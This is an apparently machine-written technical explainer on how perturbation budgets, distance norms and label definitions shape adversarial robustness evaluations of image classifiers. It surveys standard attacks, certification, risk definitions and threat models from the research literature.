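# Choosing perturbation budgets for adversarial robustness when people define the correct label

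## What a perturbation budget is and what it assumes about the label

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most are neural networks, which learn from pictures that people have labelled. These classifiers do very well on ordinary pictures but fail on adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier answer wrongly. The alteration is often too faint for a person to notice.

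Research on adversarial robustness measures how well a classifier keeps its answer when an attacker alters the input. These alterations are called perturbations. Any classifier will fail if the attacker can replace the whole image, so the test needs a limit. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated distance. Researchers report clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier gets right, and robust accuracy, the share that keep their original label under every attack tried within the budget. Most of the experiments use MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) or ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

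### Measuring a change to an image

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a grey image as one intensity per pixel, from 0 to 1, and a colour image as three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, so it has 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible step on the 0 to 1 scale is 1/255.

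A perturbation δ is a second list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the image x. A norm, ‖δ‖, turns that list into a single size. Three are in common use:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one number. Under an ℓ∞ budget every number in the image may move at once, each by up to ε.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
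- The ℓ0 norm counts how many entries have changed, however large each change is. For colour images Carlini and Wagner count pixels.

A perturbation budget ε is meaningful only when its norm is specified. The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in ℓ∞, which lets each color value of each pixel change by about 3% of its full range. A red value of 100, for example, could end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If all 3,072 values in an image change by the full amount, the ℓ2 size of the change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The usual ℓ2 budget for the same images is 0.5. An attacker could reach that limit by changing one value by half its range, or all of them by a little over 2/255.

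*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes matter to a classifier. The model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker moves every number by ε in whichever direction its weight makes more harmful. With n numbers and weights of average magnitude m, the total shifts by ε × m × n. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, changes that are individually invisible shift the total by about 96m, roughly as much as switching 96 typical numbers from one end of the scale to the other.

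The same paper gave two early reasons for expecting a classifier to ignore small changes. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the range, so a difference smaller than that carries no information. MNIST pixels are nearly all "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the digits after a change of 0.25 per pixel. Neither reason supports a budget of 8/255 on a colour photograph, because 8/255 is eight times the storage precision and the photograph's pixel values are far from binary.

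### Searching for the worst change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the field its standard objective. Let θ stand for the network's adjustable parameters, y for the label of image x, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from y. The aim is to find

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

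where E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the change within the budget that hurts most. The outer minimum is the defender's, to choose parameters for which even that change does little harm.

Nobody can solve the inner problem by trying every permitted image. At 8/255, each number in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 permitted values, so the number of permitted images can have about 3,780 digits. The usual substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient to find whether increasing or decreasing each number in the image would raise the loss, then moves each number a small fixed step in that direction. If a number is now more than ε from its original value, PGD moves it back to the limit, a step called projection. It then repeats the process. For CIFAR-10,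 Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

Measured robust accuracy depends heavily on how hard the attacker searches. One of their CIFAR-10 networks had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With the same budget for every attack, its accuracy was 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven PGD steps, and 45.8% against twenty. An attack can give only an upper bound on true robust accuracy because a stronger attack may remain undiscovered, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

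PGD can also stall for reasons unrelated to robustness. Multiplying a network's output scores by a large constant changes none of its answers, but it can shrink the gradient of the usual loss until the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack to address such failures in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of which uses a loss unaffected by such rescaling; an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation; and an attack that uses only the network's outputs, without gradients. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. It produced a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models.

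Adversarial training uses the same search as a defence. At each training step, an attack such as PGD perturbs the current batch of images within the budget, and the network trains on the perturbed images with their original labels.

Certification replaces the search with a proof that the model's answer is constant within a given distance of an input. One well-known method appears in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times over and returns the classifier's most frequent answer. If that answer has probability at least p_A under the noise, and every other answer at most p_B, the result provably cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

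R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. Certificates of this sort are sound but not complete, in the terms of *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026): a certificate guarantees a stable answer, while the lack of one does not show that an attack exists. Certification thus bounds robust accuracy from below.

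RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is the public leaderboard for this work. It runs AutoAttack on every submitted model under fixed budgets, which are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. The rules exclude some designs, such as classifiers with randomized outputs or zero gradients, because these tend to obstruct the attack without making the model robust. The site also accepts results from attacks tailored to one model. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 robust models there, 98 of them in the CIFAR-10 track at 8/255. The best of those 98 reaches 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy.

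### The label oracle

Each of these procedures compares the model's answer on the perturbed image x + δ with y, the label of the original image x, and nobody labels x + δ itself. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed this early on and described adversarial training as learning from "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

Earlier definitions of an adversarial example required a small change to an input that alters the classifier's answer. In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) added the condition that an oracle, the decision process that generates the true labels for a task, gives both inputs the same label. For images, the oracle is often a group of human annotators. For malicious PDF files, it can be a virtual machine that opens the file and records what happens. Wang and colleagues argued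 that this condition had seemed unnecessary because previous authors silently assumed that nearby inputs share a label almost everywhere. For convenience, they assumed that the oracle makes no mistakes, although real annotators disagree with each other.

An oracle that must always choose a class is unrealistic in another way, since most possible arrangements of pixels show nothing at all. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, therefore let the oracle O return either a class or the symbol ⊥, meaning that the input has no label. With that in place they define the smallest label-changing distance of an image x with label y:

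ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : O(x + δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }

ε*(x) is the size of the smallest change to image x that would make people give it a different label. It varies from image to image, while the budget ε is normally the same for the whole dataset. For example, a 3 that needs one short stroke to become an 8 has a smaller ε*(x) than a 3 with wide gaps.

The standard test is fair if every change within ε leaves the oracle's label the same. Croce and colleagues openly rely on this assumption. They take thresholds from the literature, "chosen such that the true label should stay the same", but give no measurement showing that it does. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their label, yet Salvatore and colleagues still wrote in 2026 that the perturbations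 that fool networks do not fool people.

Keeping ε below ε*(x) is necessary for the assumption to hold but not quite sufficient, because the definition of ε*(x) excludes images with no label. Mądry and colleagues give the extreme case, in which an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. People would give that grey image no label, so it does not affect ε*(x), but under the standard test a classifier must still give it the original picture's label. No classifier can do this for both a 3 and a 7, because the same grey image would need two different labels.

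### When the budget is too small or too large

A perturbation budget is the largest change to an image that a robustness test allows. Suppose people would call the test image x a 3. The distance ε*(x) is the size of the smallest change that takes x to the boundary where people would start calling it a 5. The test requires the model to answer "3" for every image within the budget of x.

Suppose the circle has a radius of 2 km. The model might answer "8" at a place 4 km from x on the same bank, where anyone would still read a 3. No attack within the budget can reach this failure, so the model passes despite it.

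If we widen the circle to 7 km, it includes a strip of the far bank, where people read the images as 5s. The test then counts x as successfully attacked if a model correctly classifies an image on the strip as a 5, and gives full credit if the model wrongly keeps classifying those images as 3s. Even a classifier that agreed with people on every possible image would therefore lose points. Adversarial training with this budget teaches models to misclassify the strip, because it labels every image in the circle "3".

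A radius just under 5 km avoids wrong credit at x, but the test is still incomplete. The region of 3s on the near bank may extend 50 km from the river, and a circle that stops short of the water would cover very little of it.

A sensitivity adversarial example is a perturbed input that changes the model's answer but not the true label. An invariance adversarial example is a perturbed input that changes the true label but not the model's answer. For a classifier f and an image x that it classifies correctly, Tramèr and colleagues call x′ an invariance adversarial example within ε if f(x′) = f(x), if the true label O(x′) is a class other than O(x) and is not ⊥, and if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Without the bound on size, if x were a 3, any ordinary 5 that the model misreads as a 3 would qualify. For sensitivity examples, they require only that the model's answer changes within ε, and they assume that the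 true label does not. If that assumption holds, invariance examples can exist only outside the budget, but if it fails, both kinds of error can occur within it.

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) draw the same distinction and include the oracle in both definitions. They illustrate it with a classifier that gives every input the same answer. No perturbation changes its output, so it has no sensitivity examples at any budget, but it is useless. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting a single class in this way. Clean accuracy reveals this failure, but it does not reveal a model that classifies the original test images correctly and then keeps the same answer for nearby images whose correct label has changed. A certificate does not reveal such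 a model either, because it covers only the model's answer, not the oracle's. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found perturbed digits within a published defence's certified ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 that people read as different digits.

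## Deciding what counts as an error on a perturbed input

A tester who scores a classifier's answer on a perturbed image needs something to compare that answer with. Standard benchmarks use the label of the original image, but there are other options. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the published definitions by what they compare the answer with. Let f be the classifier and O the label oracle, and suppose for now that the oracle gives every input a class. For an input x drawn at random from the data and a budget ε, the definitions are as follows, where ∃ means "there is":

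- Prediction-change risk = Pr[ ∃ x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x) ]. The tester compares the model's answer with its own answer on the original input, and needs no labels at all.
- Constant-in-the-ball risk = Pr[ ∃ x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ O(x) ]. The tester needs the label of the original input, which every test set supplies.
- Exact-in-the-ball risk = Pr[ ∃ x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ O(x′) ]. The tester needs the true label of the perturbed input, which nobody has normally recorded.

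The "ball" is the set of all inputs within ε of x. The names "constant" and "exact" come from *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019). Diochnos and colleagues call the same two quantities corrupted-instance risk and error-region risk. The robust accuracy on leaderboards estimates one minus the constant-in-the-ball risk. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced the widely used training method TRADES, also defines robust error as the constant-in-the-ball risk.

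If a model classifies the original image correctly, a sensitivity adversarial example is an error under all three definitions, while an invariance adversarial example is an error only under the exact-in-the-ball definition. If the true label changes and the model correctly follows it, its prediction is still an error under the prediction-change and constant-in-the-ball definitions.

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) states that there is no universally agreed definition. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that researchers who confuse different definitions can make claims that only appear to contradict each other.

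### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose each input is a number drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The true label is 1 for inputs of 0 or more and 0 for negative inputs, and the attacker may move an input by up to 0.1. A perfect classifier switches its answer at 0. Another classifier switches at 0.05, so it mislabels the inputs from 0 to 0.05, which are 2.5% of the total.

An input at −0.03 has the label 0, and the attacker can move it to 0.02. The perfect classifier outputs 1 there, which is correct but differs from the original input's label. The attacker can do this to every input between −0.1 and 0.1, a length of 0.2 out of a total of 2, so the constant-in-the-ball risk is 0.10. The exact-in-the-ball risk is 0 because the classifier is never wrong.

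For the flawed classifier, an attacker must move an input labelled 0 up to at least 0.05, which is possible if the input starts between −0.05 and 0. The attacker must move an input labelled 1 below 0.05, which is possible if it starts between 0 and 0.15. These intervals have lengths 0.05 and 0.15, so the constant-in-the-ball risk is again 0.10. To produce an exact-in-the-ball error, the attacker must move the input to between 0 and 0.05, where the classifier is wrong. This is possible for inputs between −0.1 and 0.15, so the exact-in-the-ball risk is 0.125.

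| | Switches at 0 (perfect) | Switches at 0.05 | Always answers 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on unmodified inputs | 0 | 0.025 | 0.50 |
| Prediction-change risk | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Constant-in-the-ball risk | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Exact-in-the-ball risk | 0 | 0.125 | 0.55 |

Of the three robust risks, only exact-in-the-ball risk separates the perfect classifier from the flawed one. Constant-in-the-ball risk is 0.10 for every switching point between −0.1 and 0.1, and no classifier can score lower. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) derives a related limit from the overlap between classes, which a later section covers.

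Exact-in-the-ball risk can be high even for a classifier that is rarely wrong. A classifier that switches at 0.001 is wrong on only 0.05% of inputs, yet its risk is 0.1005, because the attacker needs to reach only one point in the region where it is wrong. The effect is worse with many dimensions. Diochnos and colleagues studied strings of n random bits and found that, for any classifier with an initial error of 1%, an attacker can raise the exact-in-the-ball risk to 50% by flipping about 1.17√n bits. With 10,000 bits, that is about 117 flips. They note that random bits are a poor model of images, so the figure does not carry over to photographs.

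### How the best classifier changes as the budget grows

On the same line of inputs, the perfect classifier's constant-in-the-ball risk equals the budget, so it rises from 0.3 at a budget of 0.3 to 0.6 at a budget of 0.6. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a risk of 0.5 at every budget. Above a budget of 0.5, therefore, a researcher who minimizes constant-in-the-ball risk would choose the constant classifier over the perfect one.

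Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, explains that, in general, as the ball grows to cover the whole input space, the classifier that minimizes constant-in-the-ball risk becomes a constant function, while the true labelling minimizes exact-in-the-ball risk. A constant classifier minimizes prediction-change risk at every budget.

The reversal can occur even with a small budget. In one of Gourdeau's examples, the inputs are strings of random bits, the label is 1 only when certain chosen bits are all 1, and the attacker can flip one bit. With three chosen bits, the true rule gives 1 on one-eighth of the inputs, and flipping any of the three changes the label. On another three-eighths, exactly one chosen bit is 0, and flipping that bit also changes the label. The true rule therefore has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 0.5, while a classifier that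 always answers 0 has a risk of 0.125. Gourdeau and colleagues give a more extreme case, where the label depends on whether the number of 1s among the chosen bits is odd or even. Flipping any chosen bit changes the label, so the true rule has a risk of 1.

Prediction-change risk can also make a poor classifier look safe. Suppose the true rule requires five particular bits to be 1, but a model has learned to require a hundred. By the formulas of Diochnos and colleagues, an attacker must flip about 50 bits on average to change the model's prediction. Making the model wrong takes at most six flips, because setting the five relevant bits to 1 makes the true label 1, while the model almost always still outputs 0.

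### Leaving out perturbations that change the label

Some researchers keep the original label as the reference and exclude perturbations that change the correct label. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) counts a perturbation as adversarial only if the model classifies x correctly, the reference labeller (for images, a person) gives x and x′ the same label, and the model gives x′ a different one. Errors on the original inputs count towards ordinary risk instead. Under this definition, the perfect classifier in the one-dimensional example has an adversarial risk of 0. The classifier that switches at 0.05 has an adversarial risk of 0.05 and an ordinary risk of 0.025.

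Suggala and colleagues proposed this definition to answer a claim that accuracy and robustness inevitably conflict. A Bayes optimal classifier gives each input its most probable label, so no classifier has a lower ordinary error. They proved that if the reference labeller is Bayes optimal, every classifier that minimizes ordinary risk plus any multiple of adversarial risk under this definition is also Bayes optimal. Under the usual definition, the same guarantee requires a margin condition, in which the probability of drawing an input within ε of a point with a different optimal label must be zero. If no Bayes optimal classifier satisfies this condition, putting enough weight on robustness reduces accuracy.

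They illustrated this with points in two squares whose facing edges are 2 apart. Each square had a different majority class, which made up 70% of its labels, so the lowest possible error was 0.3. Linear classifiers trained on 100,000 points under the usual definition kept an error of 0.3 for ℓ∞ budgets up to 1. Beyond 1, the attacker can push points past the midpoint between the squares, and the error rose above 0.3 with a heavy weight on robustness.

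This does not make adversarial training unnecessary, because the theorem assumes that the learner can choose any function and knows the data distribution. Suggala and colleagues showed that a realistic learner can produce a linear classifier whose error is within 0.02 of the lowest possible but whose adversarial risk is at least 0.95. Such a classifier puts tiny weights on many irrelevant features, and an attacker can change all of those features at once without affecting the true label.

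The definition's weakness is that it excludes any perturbation that changes the true label, so it misses invariance adversarial examples. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) defines a closely related loss, the constrained-adversary loss, and notes that a model that passes either the constant-in-the-ball or the exact-in-the-ball test at x also passes the constrained-adversary test, which makes it the most lenient of the three.

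Chowdhury and Urner (2021) later proposed giving each input its own radius in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*. They constructed data with a clear gap between two classes in which a radius only slightly too large makes the most accurate classifier and the most robust one disagree on half of all inputs. Their adaptive loss requires a model to keep its label constant around each input only as far as a Bayes optimal classifier does, so an optimal classifier incurs no robustness penalty.

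The rule is severe when applied in full. In the one-dimensional example, the true label stays at 1 from 0.9 down to 0, so the classifier that switches at 0.05 fails at every input above 0, including 0.9, and its adaptive risk is 0.5. Chowdhury and Urner's practical version shrinks the radius to a fraction of the distance to the nearest training example with a different label. If the fraction is one-half or less, balls around examples with different labels never overlap. At one-half, and with plentiful data, the same classifier's risk is about 0.05.

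### The self-consistent robust error

So far each input has had one correct label. Real labels are less certain, and Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, found that this uncertainty creates a conflict even if the most probable label never changes. They write p(y|x) for the true probability of label y given input x, which one can picture as the share of annotators who would choose y. The model's own probabilities are p_θ(y|x). In expected form, the usual training objective is to minimize

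E[ max over x′ in B(x) of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p_θ(y|x′) ) ]

where B(x) is the set of allowed inputs around x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero only when the two are identical.

Imagine that 90% of annotators call x a 3, and 70% call a nearby x′ a 3, with the rest choosing 8 in both cases. A model that reproduced these shares exactly would give x′ a probability of 0.7 for "3". The objective compares that 0.7 with the 0.9 that belongs to x, so the model incurs a loss of about 0.12 for being right. The true label distribution is therefore not optimal under an objective meant to measure agreement with it. Pang and colleagues call this a paradox and blame it for part of the observed trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Their amended version, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), changes one symbol:

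E[ max over x′ in B(x) of KL( p(y|x′) ‖ p_θ(y|x′) ) ]

In SCORE, the attacker still looks for the worst point in the ball, but the model's prediction is compared with the true label distribution at that point. This makes SCORE the counterpart of exact-in-the-ball risk for probabilities. The true distribution has zero error, so it is optimal. In a one-dimensional demonstration with 60,000 training points, a small network trained on the usual objective learned probabilities that were visibly too smooth, while the same network trained on SCORE came close to the true probabilities.

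That demonstration used a known label distribution. For real images nobody has a formula for p(y|x′), and an attack on SCORE needs to know how it changes as the image changes. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate this and found the estimates too noisy to use. They turned instead to a bound. If a true distance D replaces KL, the triangle inequality gives

|R_usual − C| ≤ R_SCORE ≤ R_usual + C

where C is the average, over inputs, of the largest distance between p(y|x) and p(y|x′) within the ball. C depends on the data and not on the model. The right-hand side means that training on the usual objective also pushes SCORE down, at least at first. The left-hand side means that pushing the usual error below C forces SCORE up again, because the model has become smoother than the truth. In their toy problem C was about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise when the usual error reached that level. They offer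 this as a possible explanation of why adversarially trained networks often do best when training stops early.

Training with plain distances worked poorly in practice, so the main experiments replaced KL with squared error. The following results are for CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at 8/255. For a small network trained with PGD, the change raised robust accuracy from 48.39% to 49.41% and lowered clean accuracy from 82.46% to 82.13%. With TRADES, which adds a penalty for differences between the model's outputs on the original and perturbed images, clean accuracy rose from 81.47% to 83.50% and robust accuracy from 49.14% to 49.44%. For a larger network trained with a million extra generated images, clean accuracy rose from 85.97% to 88.10% and robust accuracy from 60.73% to 61.51%. That last gain in clean accuracy depends partly on the weight of the TRADES penalty.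 In separate runs with squared error, lowering the weight from 6 to 4 raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 87.89%.

These are useful improvements in training, but they are weak evidence about perturbations that change the label. For testing, Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable label is the same throughout the ball. They keep the standard benchmark because exact-in-the-ball and constant-in-the-ball error are equal under that assumption. Their scores therefore cannot show whether a model trained with squared error predicts the new label when a perturbation changes it. Pang and colleagues also acknowledge that some trade-off remains when training data are limited.

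### When the true label of a perturbed input is unknown

Exact-in-the-ball risk fits the idea of a correct classifier better than the other definitions do, but measuring it requires labels for perturbed inputs, which a test set does not contain. Liu uses constant-in-the-ball risk for this reason. Balcan and colleagues add that a perturbed input may lie outside the natural data, where its true label is hard to obtain.

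Ordinary data can fail to determine the correct label on a perturbed input, a problem separate from the expense of human labels, which a later section covers. Gourdeau and colleagues describe data in which the first two bits of every input are equal and the true label is either the first bit or the second. No amount of ordinary data can reveal which, but the two rules disagree once one of those bits is flipped. If the true rule is chosen by coin toss, any learner's exact-in-the-ball risk at a budget of one bit averages at least 0.5, even though its ordinary error can be zero.

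Extra labels are not always enough. Gourdeau (2023) considered a learner that can request labels for individual points near the training data, and found that for some simple rules on random bits, the amount of data needed still grows exponentially with the budget. A stronger kind of query solves this problem. The learner asks whether the model labels every input within the budget correctly, and receives a counterexample if it doesn't. A human annotator can label individual points but could hardly answer the stronger query, because that would mean checking every image within the budget.

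This objection rules out an exact measurement, but constant-in-the-ball risk can't be measured exactly either. Gourdeau and colleagues note that for real-valued inputs, neither quantity can generally be computed by trying every point. Testers accept an attack's result as a one-sided bound there, and they can do the same for exact-in-the-ball risk. A single perturbed image that people call a 5 and the model classifies as a 3 proves an exact-in-the-ball failure at x, regardless of the other images in the ball. The search is slower because a person must judge each new candidate, whereas PGD can evaluate its loss automatically. Diochnos and colleagues similarly separate the definition of risk from the methods for approximating it, and treat the other definitions as possible approximations.

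Images without any label need a separate rule. If the oracle returns ⊥ for a uniform grey image, the exact-in-the-ball formula, taken literally, counts any class the model outputs as an error, so even a classifier that matched people on every recognizable image would fail. The tester must either exclude such images or allow the model to decline to answer.

When the true label is constant throughout every ball, constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball risk are equal. Prediction-change risk equals both if the model is also right on all the original inputs. In the one-dimensional example, removing every input less than 0.1 from 0 leaves a gap between the classes, and the perfect classifier then has zero risk under all three definitions. The classifier that switches at 0.05 is right on every remaining input, and its risk is about 0.028 under all three.

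Gourdeau suggests that such a gap generally exists in CIFAR-10, where boats and dogs look nothing alike, but not always in MNIST, where a 3 easily becomes an 8. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that some attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their label, which is a reason for doubt about CIFAR-10 too.

Even without a perfect gap, constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball risk can differ only because of inputs whose ball contains a label change. Setting unlabelled images aside, the difference is therefore at most the share of inputs with ε*(x) ≤ ε. In the one-dimensional example, that share is 0.10, and the perfect classifier's two risks differ by exactly that amount. If the share is 1% at a given budget, an ordinary benchmark score is within one percentage point of the score that exact labels would give under an equally strong attack. If the share is 20%, the benchmark could rank a worse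 model above a better one.

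## Choosing what the budget should guarantee and how distance is measured

A benchmark score is reliable only if perturbations within the budget can change the correct label of few test images. That number depends on the size of the budget and the distance metric, and researchers choose both with different aims. Some want perturbations that nobody would notice. Others allow visible perturbations as long as the correct label stays the same. Security researchers may instead start from what a real attacker could do to the input.

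These aims permit different changes. Few people will notice if a whole photograph is moved one pixel to the left, but for most images this is a large perturbation in any of the usual norms. A line drawn across a handwritten 3 is obvious, but the digit is still a 3. Any vandal can put a bag over a stop sign, which hides the sign completely.

People who cannot tell two images apart will give them the same label, except perhaps for borderline images on which their answers vary anyway. A budget small enough to hide the change should therefore preserve the label too, though a much larger budget may also preserve it. The changes a real attacker can make may be smaller or larger than the limit for hiding the change or the limit for preserving the label.

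### What a real attacker can do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined more than fifty papers on defences against small perturbations. Nearly all gave the attacker a random test input and a norm budget, and many cited security as the reason. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers face such rules, and sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

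- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an input and must change it so slightly that no person can detect the change.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker receives an input and may change it in any way that keeps its content. A photograph of a particular person must still clearly show that person.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that a person would take for a real input.
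- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries a required content, such as an advertisement in a spam email or working malicious code.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything at all.

A spammer who composes an image from scratch has no original to stay close to, so a perturbation budget does not describe the attack. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match starts from an original and has to get it past an automated copyright filter. But the viewers want the stream to get through and will tolerate cropping or a large added border, so the change need not be small.

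Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling real case in which an attacker's change to the input had to be undetectable. A subtle attack may stay in use for longer or be easier to deny, but an attacker who fails with a subtle change can try a more visible one. They especially criticized a common example in this literature, in which an attacker slightly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works, and cars must cope with missing signs in any case.

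An attacker can also submit unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier by raising the error rate on such images. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument. He held that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them, and that small perturbations remain a useful subject for basic research.

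Gilmer and colleagues tested content-preserving attacks on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained at a budget of 0.3. One attack changed only background pixels, those more than two pixels away from any bright part of the digit. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Another attack drew a line at a random angle across the image and typically needed six tries to cause an error. The background perturbations were so large in every norm that a ball of the same size would include images of other digits. No norm budget could cover the background attack and still preserve the label.

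This is a good reason not to treat a norm budget as a model of a real attacker. Gilmer and colleagues describe a more modest use, label propagation, in which a tester confidently copies a known label to nearby unlabelled points and can then evaluate a model automatically on images outside the test set. They say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the norm ball as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems. For label propagation, changes within the budget must preserve the label, but they can be visible, and the budget doesn't have to match a real attacker's limits.

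### Where the usual budgets came from

The early papers mixed these aims. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.007 on ImageNet, which was the smallest change an 8-bit image can store, converted to their network's input scale. They justified 0.25 on MNIST by saying that people could still read the digits, which is an argument about the label and does not imply that the change is invisible. On CIFAR-10 they used 0.1 without giving a reason, on preprocessed images whose values had a standard deviation of about 0.5. Two years later, Carlini and Wagner described the same attack and wrote that its ε is small enough to be undetectable.

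Mądry and colleagues set the values that became standard, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They wanted the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity, and used the ℓ∞ ball because earlier work had studied it. They do not explain either number in the main text. They describe developing better notions of perceptual similarity as an important direction for future work.

Simple arithmetic partly supports a budget of 0.3 on MNIST. A black pixel can rise no higher than 0.3 and a white one can fall no lower than 0.7, so treating values below 0.5 as black and the rest as white recovers a purely black-and-white digit exactly. Grey pixels along the edges of a stroke can cross 0.5, so they may not be recovered.

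Training on MNIST can succeed at budgets above 0.3, although an early attempt failed. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) retrained the MNIST network at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, had no success above 0.3, and attributed this to clearly perceptible distortion. Tramèr and colleagues later trained a network at 0.4, after a first round of training against a weaker attack, and it kept 90% accuracy against PGD at that budget. The earlier failure therefore reflected the training procedure and is poor evidence about where people's labels change.

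The usual ImageNet budget is 4/255, which is four steps in 8-bit pixel values and half the usual CIFAR-10 budget. RobustBench took this budget, like its others, from earlier papers. Papers also used other values. For example, *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) used 0.3 on MNIST, 12/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. Its ImageNet budget is more than three times 4/255.

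Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, looked at the reasons researchers gave for measuring changes with norms. Of the 32 papers they surveyed, 27 used pixel norms in their attacks, and each of those 27 had more than 100 citations. About half of the 27 used norms because other papers did, 20% assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

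### Converting a budget from one norm to another

The ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0 norms belong to a family, the ℓp norms. For finite p above 0, the ℓp size of a perturbation is the sum of the pth powers of its absolute changes, raised to the power 1/p. If an attacker changes s values by the same amount a, this gives

‖δ‖_p = a × s^(1/p)

The ℓ2 size is therefore a√s, while the ℓ∞ size is a, however many values change. For any perturbation of an image with n values,

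‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n × ‖δ‖∞

The left inequality becomes an equality when only one value changes, and the right one does when every value changes by the same amount. The table applies these inequalities to the usual ℓ∞ budgets.

| Images | Number of values | Usual ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 size if every value changes by that budget | Change per value if an ℓ2 size of 0.5 covers the image evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
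| MNIST, 28 × 28 | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 4.6/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 2.3/255 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 | 0.33/255 |

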